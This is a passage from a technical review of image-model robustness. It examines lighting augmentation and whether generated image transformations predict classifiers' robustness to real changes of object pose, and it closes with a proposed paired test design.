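The random hue changes covered the full colour circle, so a red ball could appear blue in training while the instruction still read "red", a mismatch like the one created when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a red or a blue ball on command, the model trained with random changes succeeded in at most 48.8 per cent of attempts, against 78.8 per cent for the one trained on original pictures. A robot that reliably picked up a ball but chose its colour at random would succeed half the time. When Watanabe and colleagues left the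 hue alone and kept the other changes, success rose to 95.0 per cent in normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. A lighting test that used only tasks that do not depend on colour would not have revealed this drop in success.

Another approach is to train on realistically relit images. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a video generator to redraw a robot's camera recordings under four new lighting environments, leaving its recorded movements unchanged. On four real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, a standard method trained under one set of lights succeeded in 13 to 50 per cent of attempts after the lighting changed substantially. The version trained with relit pictures succeeded in 83 to 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that random pixel changes cannot reproduce how light travels through a scene, but they did not include training with such changes in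 the comparison. They also changed the learning procedure to stop the robot forgetting its original skill. Without those changes, training on relit pictures gave only 57 per cent success on the USB task, so relighting alone does not explain the improvement.

Some robots become more robust to changes in lighting without any lighting changes in training. *RoboAug* (2026) varies the background and trains the model to focus on the relevant objects. The paper tested ten tasks under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions. On one task, RoboAug succeeded 75 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for GenAug, a rival training method. GenAug failed most often under strong shadows, high contrast and large shifts in the colour of the light.

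Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, tested a ResNet-50 under two kinds of real light. The model estimates the orientation of a satellite and was trained only on computer-generated images. The test photographs show a physical mock-up, 6,740 under soft diffuse light and 2,791 under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun. Dolgov trained the model with and without random changes in brightness, contrast and gamma, plus blur, noise, erased patches and an artificial glare spot. The table gives the average error in radians. Random guessing would give an error of 2.21.

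| Part of the network trained | Random changes | Diffuse light | Harsh lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers only | No | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| Final layers only | Yes | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Last stage of the ResNet as well | No | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Last stage of the ResNet as well | Yes | 0.99 | 1.47 |

In the better network, the random changes clearly helped under diffuse light, but the improvement under the harsh lamp was smaller than the variation between training runs. This fits the theory, because diffuse light produces few hard shadows and highlights. The weaker network showed the opposite pattern, but its error rate under the lamp was so close to chance that this is weak evidence about lighting. The generated pictures also differ from real photographs in more than their lighting, so lighting causes only part of each error.

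The network's output did not indicate that it was performing poorly. Dolgov calculated error margins that contained the true orientation for 90 per cent of generated pictures, but for only 9 to 15 per cent of photographs taken under the harsh lamp.

### Photographs of one scene under many lights

A direct test would be to photograph each scene under several lights with a fixed camera and check whether the model's answer changes. Suitable collections exist, though researchers made most of them for other purposes. *WildRelight* (Wang, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One has 1,000 indoor scenes with 25 spotlight positions each, and another has 64 objects under more than 140 lights. The paper's own collection adds 30 outdoor scenes, each under 5 to 7 natural lightings between late morning and sunset. The team hand-marked leaves and clouds that had moved, so that users can exclude changes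 not caused by light.

A set of thirty real scenes, photographed at different times of day, was made to evaluate programs that redraw a photograph under new lighting. Programs trained on synthetic pictures performed poorly on these scenes, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use such programs to generate lighting tests. Thirty scenes are too few to estimate a classifier's accuracy closely, but they can reveal answers that change with the time of day.

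Collections with a separate photograph for each lamp allow more realistic tests. Because light adds, a weighted sum of the photographs, with no negative weights, is the picture the camera would record if each lamp's strength were multiplied by its weight. It includes the correct shadows, highlights and reflections between surfaces. *Dior* (2026) uses such sums of rendered pictures to train a relighting program. A tester could use sums of photographs as test images, with the lamps' strengths as the parameters of the test range. The sums must use the sensor's raw readings, before the camera applies gamma, and they cover only the lamp positions in the collection. These lighting changes do not form a group, because no lamp gives off negative light to cancel another.

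## Whether generated tests predict robustness to real changes of pose

Training on changes of hue and contrast helped a simulated robot cope with a spotlight that no contrast change could reproduce. Similarly, a model's score on a generated test of warped pictures may predict how well it handles an object turning, even though the turn reveals surfaces that no warp of the original picture can show.

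The claim to test is that generated transformations can rank models by their robustness to real changes of pose. If it is right, then when two models are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, the one that does better on generated transformations should usually also do better when the object changes its pose.

### Taking ordinary accuracy out of the comparison

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so two tests can rank models alike without having anything else in common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by measuring what they call effective robustness. They plot the accuracy of many standard models on ordinary test pictures against their accuracy on changed ones, and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

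$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

In their example, one model's score drops from 80 to 75 per cent on the changed pictures, and another's drops from 90 to 76. The second model still scores higher, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

With many models, the claim becomes a statement about a partial correlation. Let $A$ be accuracy on ordinary pictures, $G$ accuracy on generated transformations and $R$ accuracy on real changes of pose. The correlation between $G$ and $R$ that remains after removing the effect of $A$ is

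$$r_{GR\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GR} - r_{GA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}.$$

If the generated test and the test on real pose changes each correlate at 0.9 with ordinary accuracy and at 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is only 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. The raw correlation of 0.85 would look like strong support for the generated test, although nearly all of it would come from ordinary accuracy.

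### Why there might be a link, and why there might not

The best argument that generated tests predict robustness to real changes of pose is that both kinds of robustness may have the same source. A network that has learned from many varied pictures which parts make up a bus should recognise those parts when they rotate, shrink or bend, whether the change is real or generated. Some real changes, such as rolling the camera or moving it slightly in front of a nearly flat object, are also nearly the same as generated ones, so a network that fails on the generated version will probably fail on the real one.

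However, a model can pass a generated test for reasons unrelated to pose. A network built to be exactly invariant to quarter-turns passes a quarter-turn test before any training, but this invariance gives it no information about what the underside of a bus looks like. Augmentation can have the same weakness. Engstrom and colleagues' networks partly learned the black corners that image rotation leaves behind, which do not appear when an object turns.

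The two arguments differ on what limits a model when an object turns. Generated tests should predict real performance well if the limit is the general quality of the model's features, but badly if the model has never seen the object's other sides.

### Rendered objects in unusual poses

The early evidence came from computer graphics. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered three-dimensional models of 30 objects on plain backgrounds and tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the pictures. Twenty of the objects were vehicles, and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. The classifier labelled 83 per cent of ordinary views correctly. When the position and orientation were random, it recognised the median object in only 3.09 per cent of pictures.

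That figure depends heavily on how they sampled the poses. All angles were equally likely, the distance varied widely, and the centre of the object could lie anywhere in the frame, so many pictures showed an object that was small, upside down or cut off by the edge. Some of these views are rare in practice. For example, a roadside camera records few buses from below.

A second experiment started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one parameter at a time to a random new value. The median failure rate was 42 per cent for sideways movement, 49 for vertical movement, 69 for turning about the vertical axis, and 81 to 83 for tilting, rolling and changing the distance. The movements most like a generated shift had the lowest failure rates. The median smallest rotation that caused an error was only between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

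The poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 99.4 per cent of the time. These rates are weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7 per cent of random poses anyway. A test that almost every model fails on almost every pose cannot rank models, so these results show that pose was a serious problem for the classifiers of the time, but not which classifiers were more robust to it.

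Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects. Its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. The network had learned how those 30 objects look from odd angles. This supports the view that missing knowledge limits robustness to pose, though 30 is a small number of objects to learn from.

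Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, replaced the random poses with a search, noting that earlier work had mainly tested two-dimensional transformations. Their method fits a neural radiance field, a model that learns from photographs of a real object to draw it from new positions, then searches for viewpoints that make a classifier fail. It represents the harmful viewpoints with a single bell curve. Ruan (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, objects that the loss has several separate peaks as the viewpoint changes, which one bell curve cannot cover. Separate peaks also caused gradient ascent over rotations and shifts to fail.

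### Changing pose, size and position one at a time

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered more than 7 million images of objects from 54 categories, with 50 objects per category, against photographic backgrounds. They trained either the final layer or all layers of 11 pretrained networks on images that mostly had one standard pose, size, position, background and lighting. They then tested the networks on new objects, changing one factor at a time. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

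| Factor changed | Final layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the networks coped with changes of position and coloured light because ordinary augmentation imitates these well, whereas changes of pose, size and background require handling the object in three dimensions. Strictly, only pose requires this. One can change the object's size or background by cutting it out of the picture, though not by transforming the whole picture.

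Their results for individual networks allow a small test of the claim if the change of position stands in for a generated shift. When the whole network was trained, the loss from position and the loss from pose correlate at 0.82 across ten of the eleven networks. Controlling for accuracy on new objects in the standard setting hardly changes this (0.81). The eleventh, a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, lost 17.7 points to position, far more than any other, but only an average amount to pose. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.38. In the other ten, the loss from coloured light is almost uncorrelated with the loss from pose (0.03).

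The correlation of 0.82 is the best support for the claim in any of these studies, but it is fragile. With ten networks, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. When only the final layer was trained, the correlation among the same ten networks was 0.52, and it fell to 0.14 without one ResNet-50. Both factors also use the same rendered objects, so some of the agreement may come from objects that are hard in any position.

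The amount of training data may be a shared cause of both kinds of robustness. Four of the architectures had one version trained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and another trained on 14 million. When the whole network was trained, the larger collection reduced the loss from position in all four and the loss from pose in three. A generated test may therefore partly measure how much varied data a model has seen, but it would still be useful for choosing between models.

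A generated test would give much less evidence about whether the chosen model is good enough. One vision transformer trained on the larger collection lost 2.8 points when the position changed, the least of any network, but 47 when the pose changed. Every fully trained network lost at least 46 points when the pose changed.

Training on more varied pictures helped, but a large gap in accuracy across poses remained even when half of the training pictures differed from the standard setting. When Ibrahim and colleagues varied the pictures of only some categories, the benefit carried over to very similar categories but hardly to others.

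### Synthetic and natural changes compared on a large scale

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. The natural tests used unmodified pictures from new sources, and the synthetic tests included noise, blur, simulated weather, compression and pixel attacks. For models with special training or extra data, they measured how effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, correlated with results on the synthetic tests. The correlation was 0.24 with average accuracy under noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks.

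This result bears only indirectly on pose, though people often cite it against generated tests in general. The summaries concern damage to pixels, and ImageNetV2 contains ordinary new photographs, few of which show unusual poses. Taori and colleagues also say that individual synthetic tests may be better predictors than the averages. Accuracy under changed brightness or blur correlated more closely with results on some natural tests, but training models on these changes did not make them much more robust on those tests.

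ObjectNet (2019) comes closer to testing pose. Its organisers had workers photograph household objects at home in assigned orientations, from assigned viewpoints and against assigned backgrounds. Among standard models, ordinary ImageNet accuracy explained 95 per cent of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy on the 113 categories the two share, after both scores were rescaled, which leaves very little for a generated test to explain. Accuracy drops substantially from ImageNet to ObjectNet, even after allowing for some doubtful labels in ObjectNet. Since orientation, viewpoint and background all change together, the drop cannot be attributed to pose alone.

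Two of the natural tests used video. They scored a model on the worst of about 20 frames surrounding a chosen frame, which often differ by a slight real movement of the object or camera. Models trained against pixel noise had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other, so robustness to a generated change did carry over to small real ones. But the training also lowered ordinary accuracy, and on the worst frames the noise-trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the original.

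Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken and found that every method that helped on synthetic damage also helped on these. Generated blur closely resembles real blur, so one would most expect a test to carry over here.

Their second collection, DeepFashion Remixed, covers changes closer to pose. They trained networks to label clothes in 48,000 pictures with one typical viewpoint, garment size, zoom and amount of occlusion, then tested them on eight sets that each changed one of these. A standard ResNet-50 scored 77.6 out of 100 on pictures like the training ones and averaged 55.1 on the eight sets. The table shows how much several methods added to each score.

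| Method | Gain on similar pictures | Gain on changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on the larger ImageNet | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| AugMix (mixed simple transformations) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Style transfer (repainting in artistic styles) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| A larger network | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Random erasure of rectangles | 1.3 | 1.3 |

No method in the experiment gained noticeably more on the changed pictures than on the similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that only ordinary performance seems to matter in this setting. The two teams disagree about synthetic tests in general, but their results agree on changes of viewpoint and size. Augmentation helped with blur and unusual textures but gave no special protection when the geometry of the scene changed.

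### Newer encoders and human judgements

Most current systems build on large encoders rather than ImageNet classifiers, and recent studies measure how stable these encoders' features are as the viewpoint changes. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tested nine encoders on 8,200 household objects, each rendered from 72 directions 5 degrees apart, and on a large collection of real objects filmed from all sides. They scored each view by the average distance between its features and those of neighbouring views, and labelled the highest-scoring 3 per cent unstable.

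The researchers call some unstable views accidental, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on, which hides its shape. The others are views that are unusual for the particular model. The table gives CLIP's percentage of correct labels. A rendered object counts as correct if the right label was among CLIP's first five, because the categories overlap.

| Objects | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
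|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Filmed | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |

Nobody can identify a painting from its edge, so errors on such accidental views are not clearly the model's fault. Any test of pose should therefore leave these views out or compare the model with people. In the study's only human comparison, one annotator sorted 2,000 rendered views into accidental and non-accidental. The encoders' classifications agreed with the annotator's 78 per cent of the time on average, from 69 per cent for CLIP to 88 per cent for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

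The encoders agreed little about which views were unusual. The overlap between two encoders' sets (the views both marked as a share of those either marked) averaged 0.12 for unusual views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.99 for stable ones. The figure for stable views is uninformative because two sets that each contain 97 per cent of the views must overlap by at least 0.94. The overlap for unusual views is low, though above the 0.02 or less expected by chance. If models' weak spots differ this much, searching for each model's own worst views should reveal more than testing a fixed set of odd poses.

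Lilova, Chakravorty and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested seven encoders on photographs of real objects. They stored the features of each small patch in some views with its correct label, then labelled the patches of a new view by finding the most similar stored features. In the easy version, the stored views were 30 degrees apart and the new views lay between them. In the extreme version, the stored views came from a single angle and the new views were 15 to 90 degrees away from it. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1.

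| Encoder | Easy | Extreme | Share of the easy score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 96% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 95% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 93% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 88% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 85% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 77% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 69% |

TIPS clearly beats SigLIP2 in the easy version but loses to it in the extreme one, so ordinary performance predicts the ranking less reliably here than it did for ObjectNet. Lilova and colleagues compared views in steps of 15 degrees and found that the score generally fell fastest over the first steps, though TIPS lost more between 15 and 30 degrees than between 0 and 15. Small generated transformations most closely resemble small changes of viewpoint, so a generated test is most likely to be informative about the loss over these first steps.

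In Shifman and Weiss's test of one-pixel shifts, DINOv2 kept the same label more often than OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. DINOv2 also kept more of its score than CLIP when the viewpoint changed. This is only weak evidence of a link between the two kinds of robustness, because the tasks were different and two tests would rank a single pair of models the same way half the time by chance.

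Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, come closer to comparing rotation in the picture plane with rotation in space on the same encoders. Some of their picture pairs showed strings of letters rotated in the picture plane, and others showed figures made of cubes, drawn from two directions in space. They gave each encoder 20,000 pairs of each kind and trained a small classifier on its features to decide whether the second picture was a rotated or mirrored version of the first.

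Several encoders retained enough information for the rotated letters, and CLIP and DINOv3 did well through their final layers. When the cubes could be viewed from any direction, only the largest DINOv3 showed any ability, and only around its eighteenth layer, so CLIP's success with rotated letters did not extend to rotated cubes. The comparison is uneven because CLIP was trained on captioned images and reads text well. The task also requires the features to record orientation, which a model that only names objects can discard.

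Accuracy fell as the angle between the cube figures grew and as more fruit was hidden in scenes of fruit on a table. Mason and colleagues compare this with the classic finding that people take longer to match two figures the further one is rotated. Similar problems are hard for people and encoders, but people usually solve them given time, while the smaller encoders failed completely on the hardest ones.

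DINOv3 is the newest model in these viewpoint comparisons. The experiments from 2018 to 2022 used networks far weaker than current ones, so their error rates should not be applied to current models. The relation between results on generated tests and on real pose changes could also have become stronger or weaker as training sets came to show objects from more viewpoints.

### Learning from real changes of pose

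If generated transformations teach a model too little about pose, one remedy is to learn from real turning objects. Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups*, gave a network pairs of pictures of the same object in two poses. Instead of forcing the two feature lists $z$ and $z'$ to be equal, they trained a transformation that carries one to the other:

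$$z' \approx \exp(t_1 L_1 + \dots + t_d L_d)\, z.$$

The matrices $L_1, \dots, L_d$ are the same for all objects, and the numbers $t_1, \dots, t_d$ specify the particular change. The exponential of a matrix builds a large change out of many tiny ones. With a single matrix, changes by $s$ and then $t$ combine to a change by $s+t$, just as rotation angles add up. Training runs as follows:

1. Compute the features of both pictures.
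2. A small network estimates the numbers $t_i$ from the two feature lists and the size of the change between the pictures.
3. Apply the resulting matrix to the features of the first picture.
4. Adjust everything so that the result lies close to the features of the second picture and far from those of other pictures, including the untransformed first picture.

The last condition keeps the network from giving all poses the same features. In another experiment, simply matching the features of different poses worked worse than learning the transformation.

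The training set contained nearly 500,000 renderings in which poses changed in steps of 4 degrees, and half of the objects appeared in varied poses. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for a standard masked autoencoder and for one trained in this way.

| Test | Standard | With learned transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects from training, in new poses | 53.0 | 66.7 |
| New rendered objects | 30.7 | 41.0 |
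| Photographs of toys from varied viewpoints | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet, rotated at random | 34.5 | 37.1 |

The network made large gains on rendered poses and also improved on objects it had never seen, which AlexNet mostly failed to do in the earlier experiment. A second type of network, VICReg, gained 7.7 points on known objects in new poses but only 1.2 on new objects. The gain on real photographs of toys was small, partly because the standard network already scored above 90 per cent.

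In the last two rows, learning about pose raised accuracy on rotated ImageNet pictures by 2.6 points and on upright ones by 3.9, so the loss from rotation grew from 29.1 points to 30.4. By that measure, learning about pose brought no extra robustness to a generated rotation.

The learned transformation can only approximate the effect of turning an object, because a matrix exponential always has an inverse, whereas turning an object hides some surfaces and reveals others. The approximation draws on what similar objects look like from the new side.

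Another approach is to search for bad viewpoints during training. Ruan alternates between finding a range of viewpoints that the network handles badly and training the network on them. According to Lilova and colleagues, this kind of training makes a network more invariant to viewpoint than rotation augmentation does.

FoCal, one of the picture-correcting methods that Kim and colleagues used as a comparison, leaves the network unchanged. As Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, it generates several versions of the input, uses CLIP and an image generator to choose the most typical-looking one, and classifies that. They applied the same procedure to generated and real changes. FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average under generated colour shifts and by 4.1 under contrast changes. It also matched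 or beat a method trained specifically to undo rotations.

To make versions with different viewpoints, a program builds a three-dimensional model from a single picture and draws it from directions 30 degrees apart. Accuracy rose from 12 to 62 per cent on the worst views of rendered objects. On frames from videos of real objects, it rose by 27 or 44 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the frames.

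These gains are probably larger than a user would see. Singhal and colleagues ranked the rendered views by the probability the original classifier gave the right label, and they chose only video frames where that probability was below 0.5 or 0.3. The original classifier was therefore bound to do badly on these pictures, and almost any other view would have been easier. Singhal and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory guarantees an invariant answer only for invertible transformations. A change of viewpoint is not invertible, and the program has to guess the hidden sides. They describe the result as approximate invariance in some easier cases.

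FoCal succeeds on both kinds of change by using a different generator for each. It undoes rotations by trying different rotations, which would not help it with a bus seen from behind. So its results are not evidence that robustness to one kind of change produces robustness to the other.

### Other reasons why two tests might agree

Ordinary accuracy is the best-known confound, and the studies reveal three more, one of which is the background. Changing the background lowered the accuracy of Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues' networks by more than 20 points on average, even though the object stayed the same. Rotating a photograph also rotates its background, so a model that relies on the background could fail the generated test and still recognise an object that turns in front of a fixed camera.

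Photographers' habits could also make the two tests agree. People tend to photograph a bus upright and from the front or side, so those views dominate the training pictures. Rotating the photograph and turning the bus both produce less common views, and a model may fail at both simply because those views are rare. Both tests would then be measuring tolerance of rare pictures. Starting the test objects in unusual poses makes this explanation easier to separate from the others, because some real turns will then lead back to a common view.

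A model can look robust merely because it was trained on pictures similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pre-training on about 14 million ImageNet pictures, a collection meant to exclude such works, reduced one network's error only from 63.9 to 62.8 per cent. Pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures, which often include artworks, reduced a larger network's error from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent. Similarly, an encoder's training data may include product videos that show the same objects as a pose test from every side, so a sound test needs objects photographed after the model was trained.

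### A paired design

The most direct test of the claim would apply generated and real changes to the same objects and run many models on both:

1. Film several hundred objects from known angles, each against a background that stays fixed while the object turns. Leave out views from which people cannot recognise the object.
2. Choose one frame of each object as the starting picture. Accuracy on these frames is $A$.
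3. Measure accuracy on frames where the object has turned by, say, 15 to 60 degrees. This is $R$.
4. Rotate, stretch and deform the starting pictures, with ranges that cost a typical model about as much accuracy as the real turns. This gives $G$ and avoids a test on which all models score near 0 or 100 per cent.
5. Calculate the partial correlation of $G$ and $R$ across the models, with $A$ held constant. Then repeat the calculation with $G$ from one half of the objects and $R$ from the other, because an object that is hard in every picture lowers both scores.

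Filming some objects while rolling the camera about its optical axis would provide a check on the generated tests. A roll rotates the whole picture, so a model's scores on the filmed and generated rotations should agree, apart from differences caused by borders and interpolation. If they did not, the test would be at fault.

The number of models matters more than the number of pictures. A study needs about 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Taori and colleagues had enough, but many of their models are closely related, so the effective number is smaller.

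None of the studies above carried out this design in full. Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of a real photograph and a rendering in the same pose, but used them to check that the renderings looked realistic. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues varied position and pose on the same objects, but with 11 networks and only rendered pictures. Singhal and colleagues tested generated and real changes on different pictures, mainly to compare one method with its rivals. Lilova and colleagues have real objects at known angles, and rotating or warping copies of their starting views would add the generated changes. With seven encoders, however, even a raw correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance.
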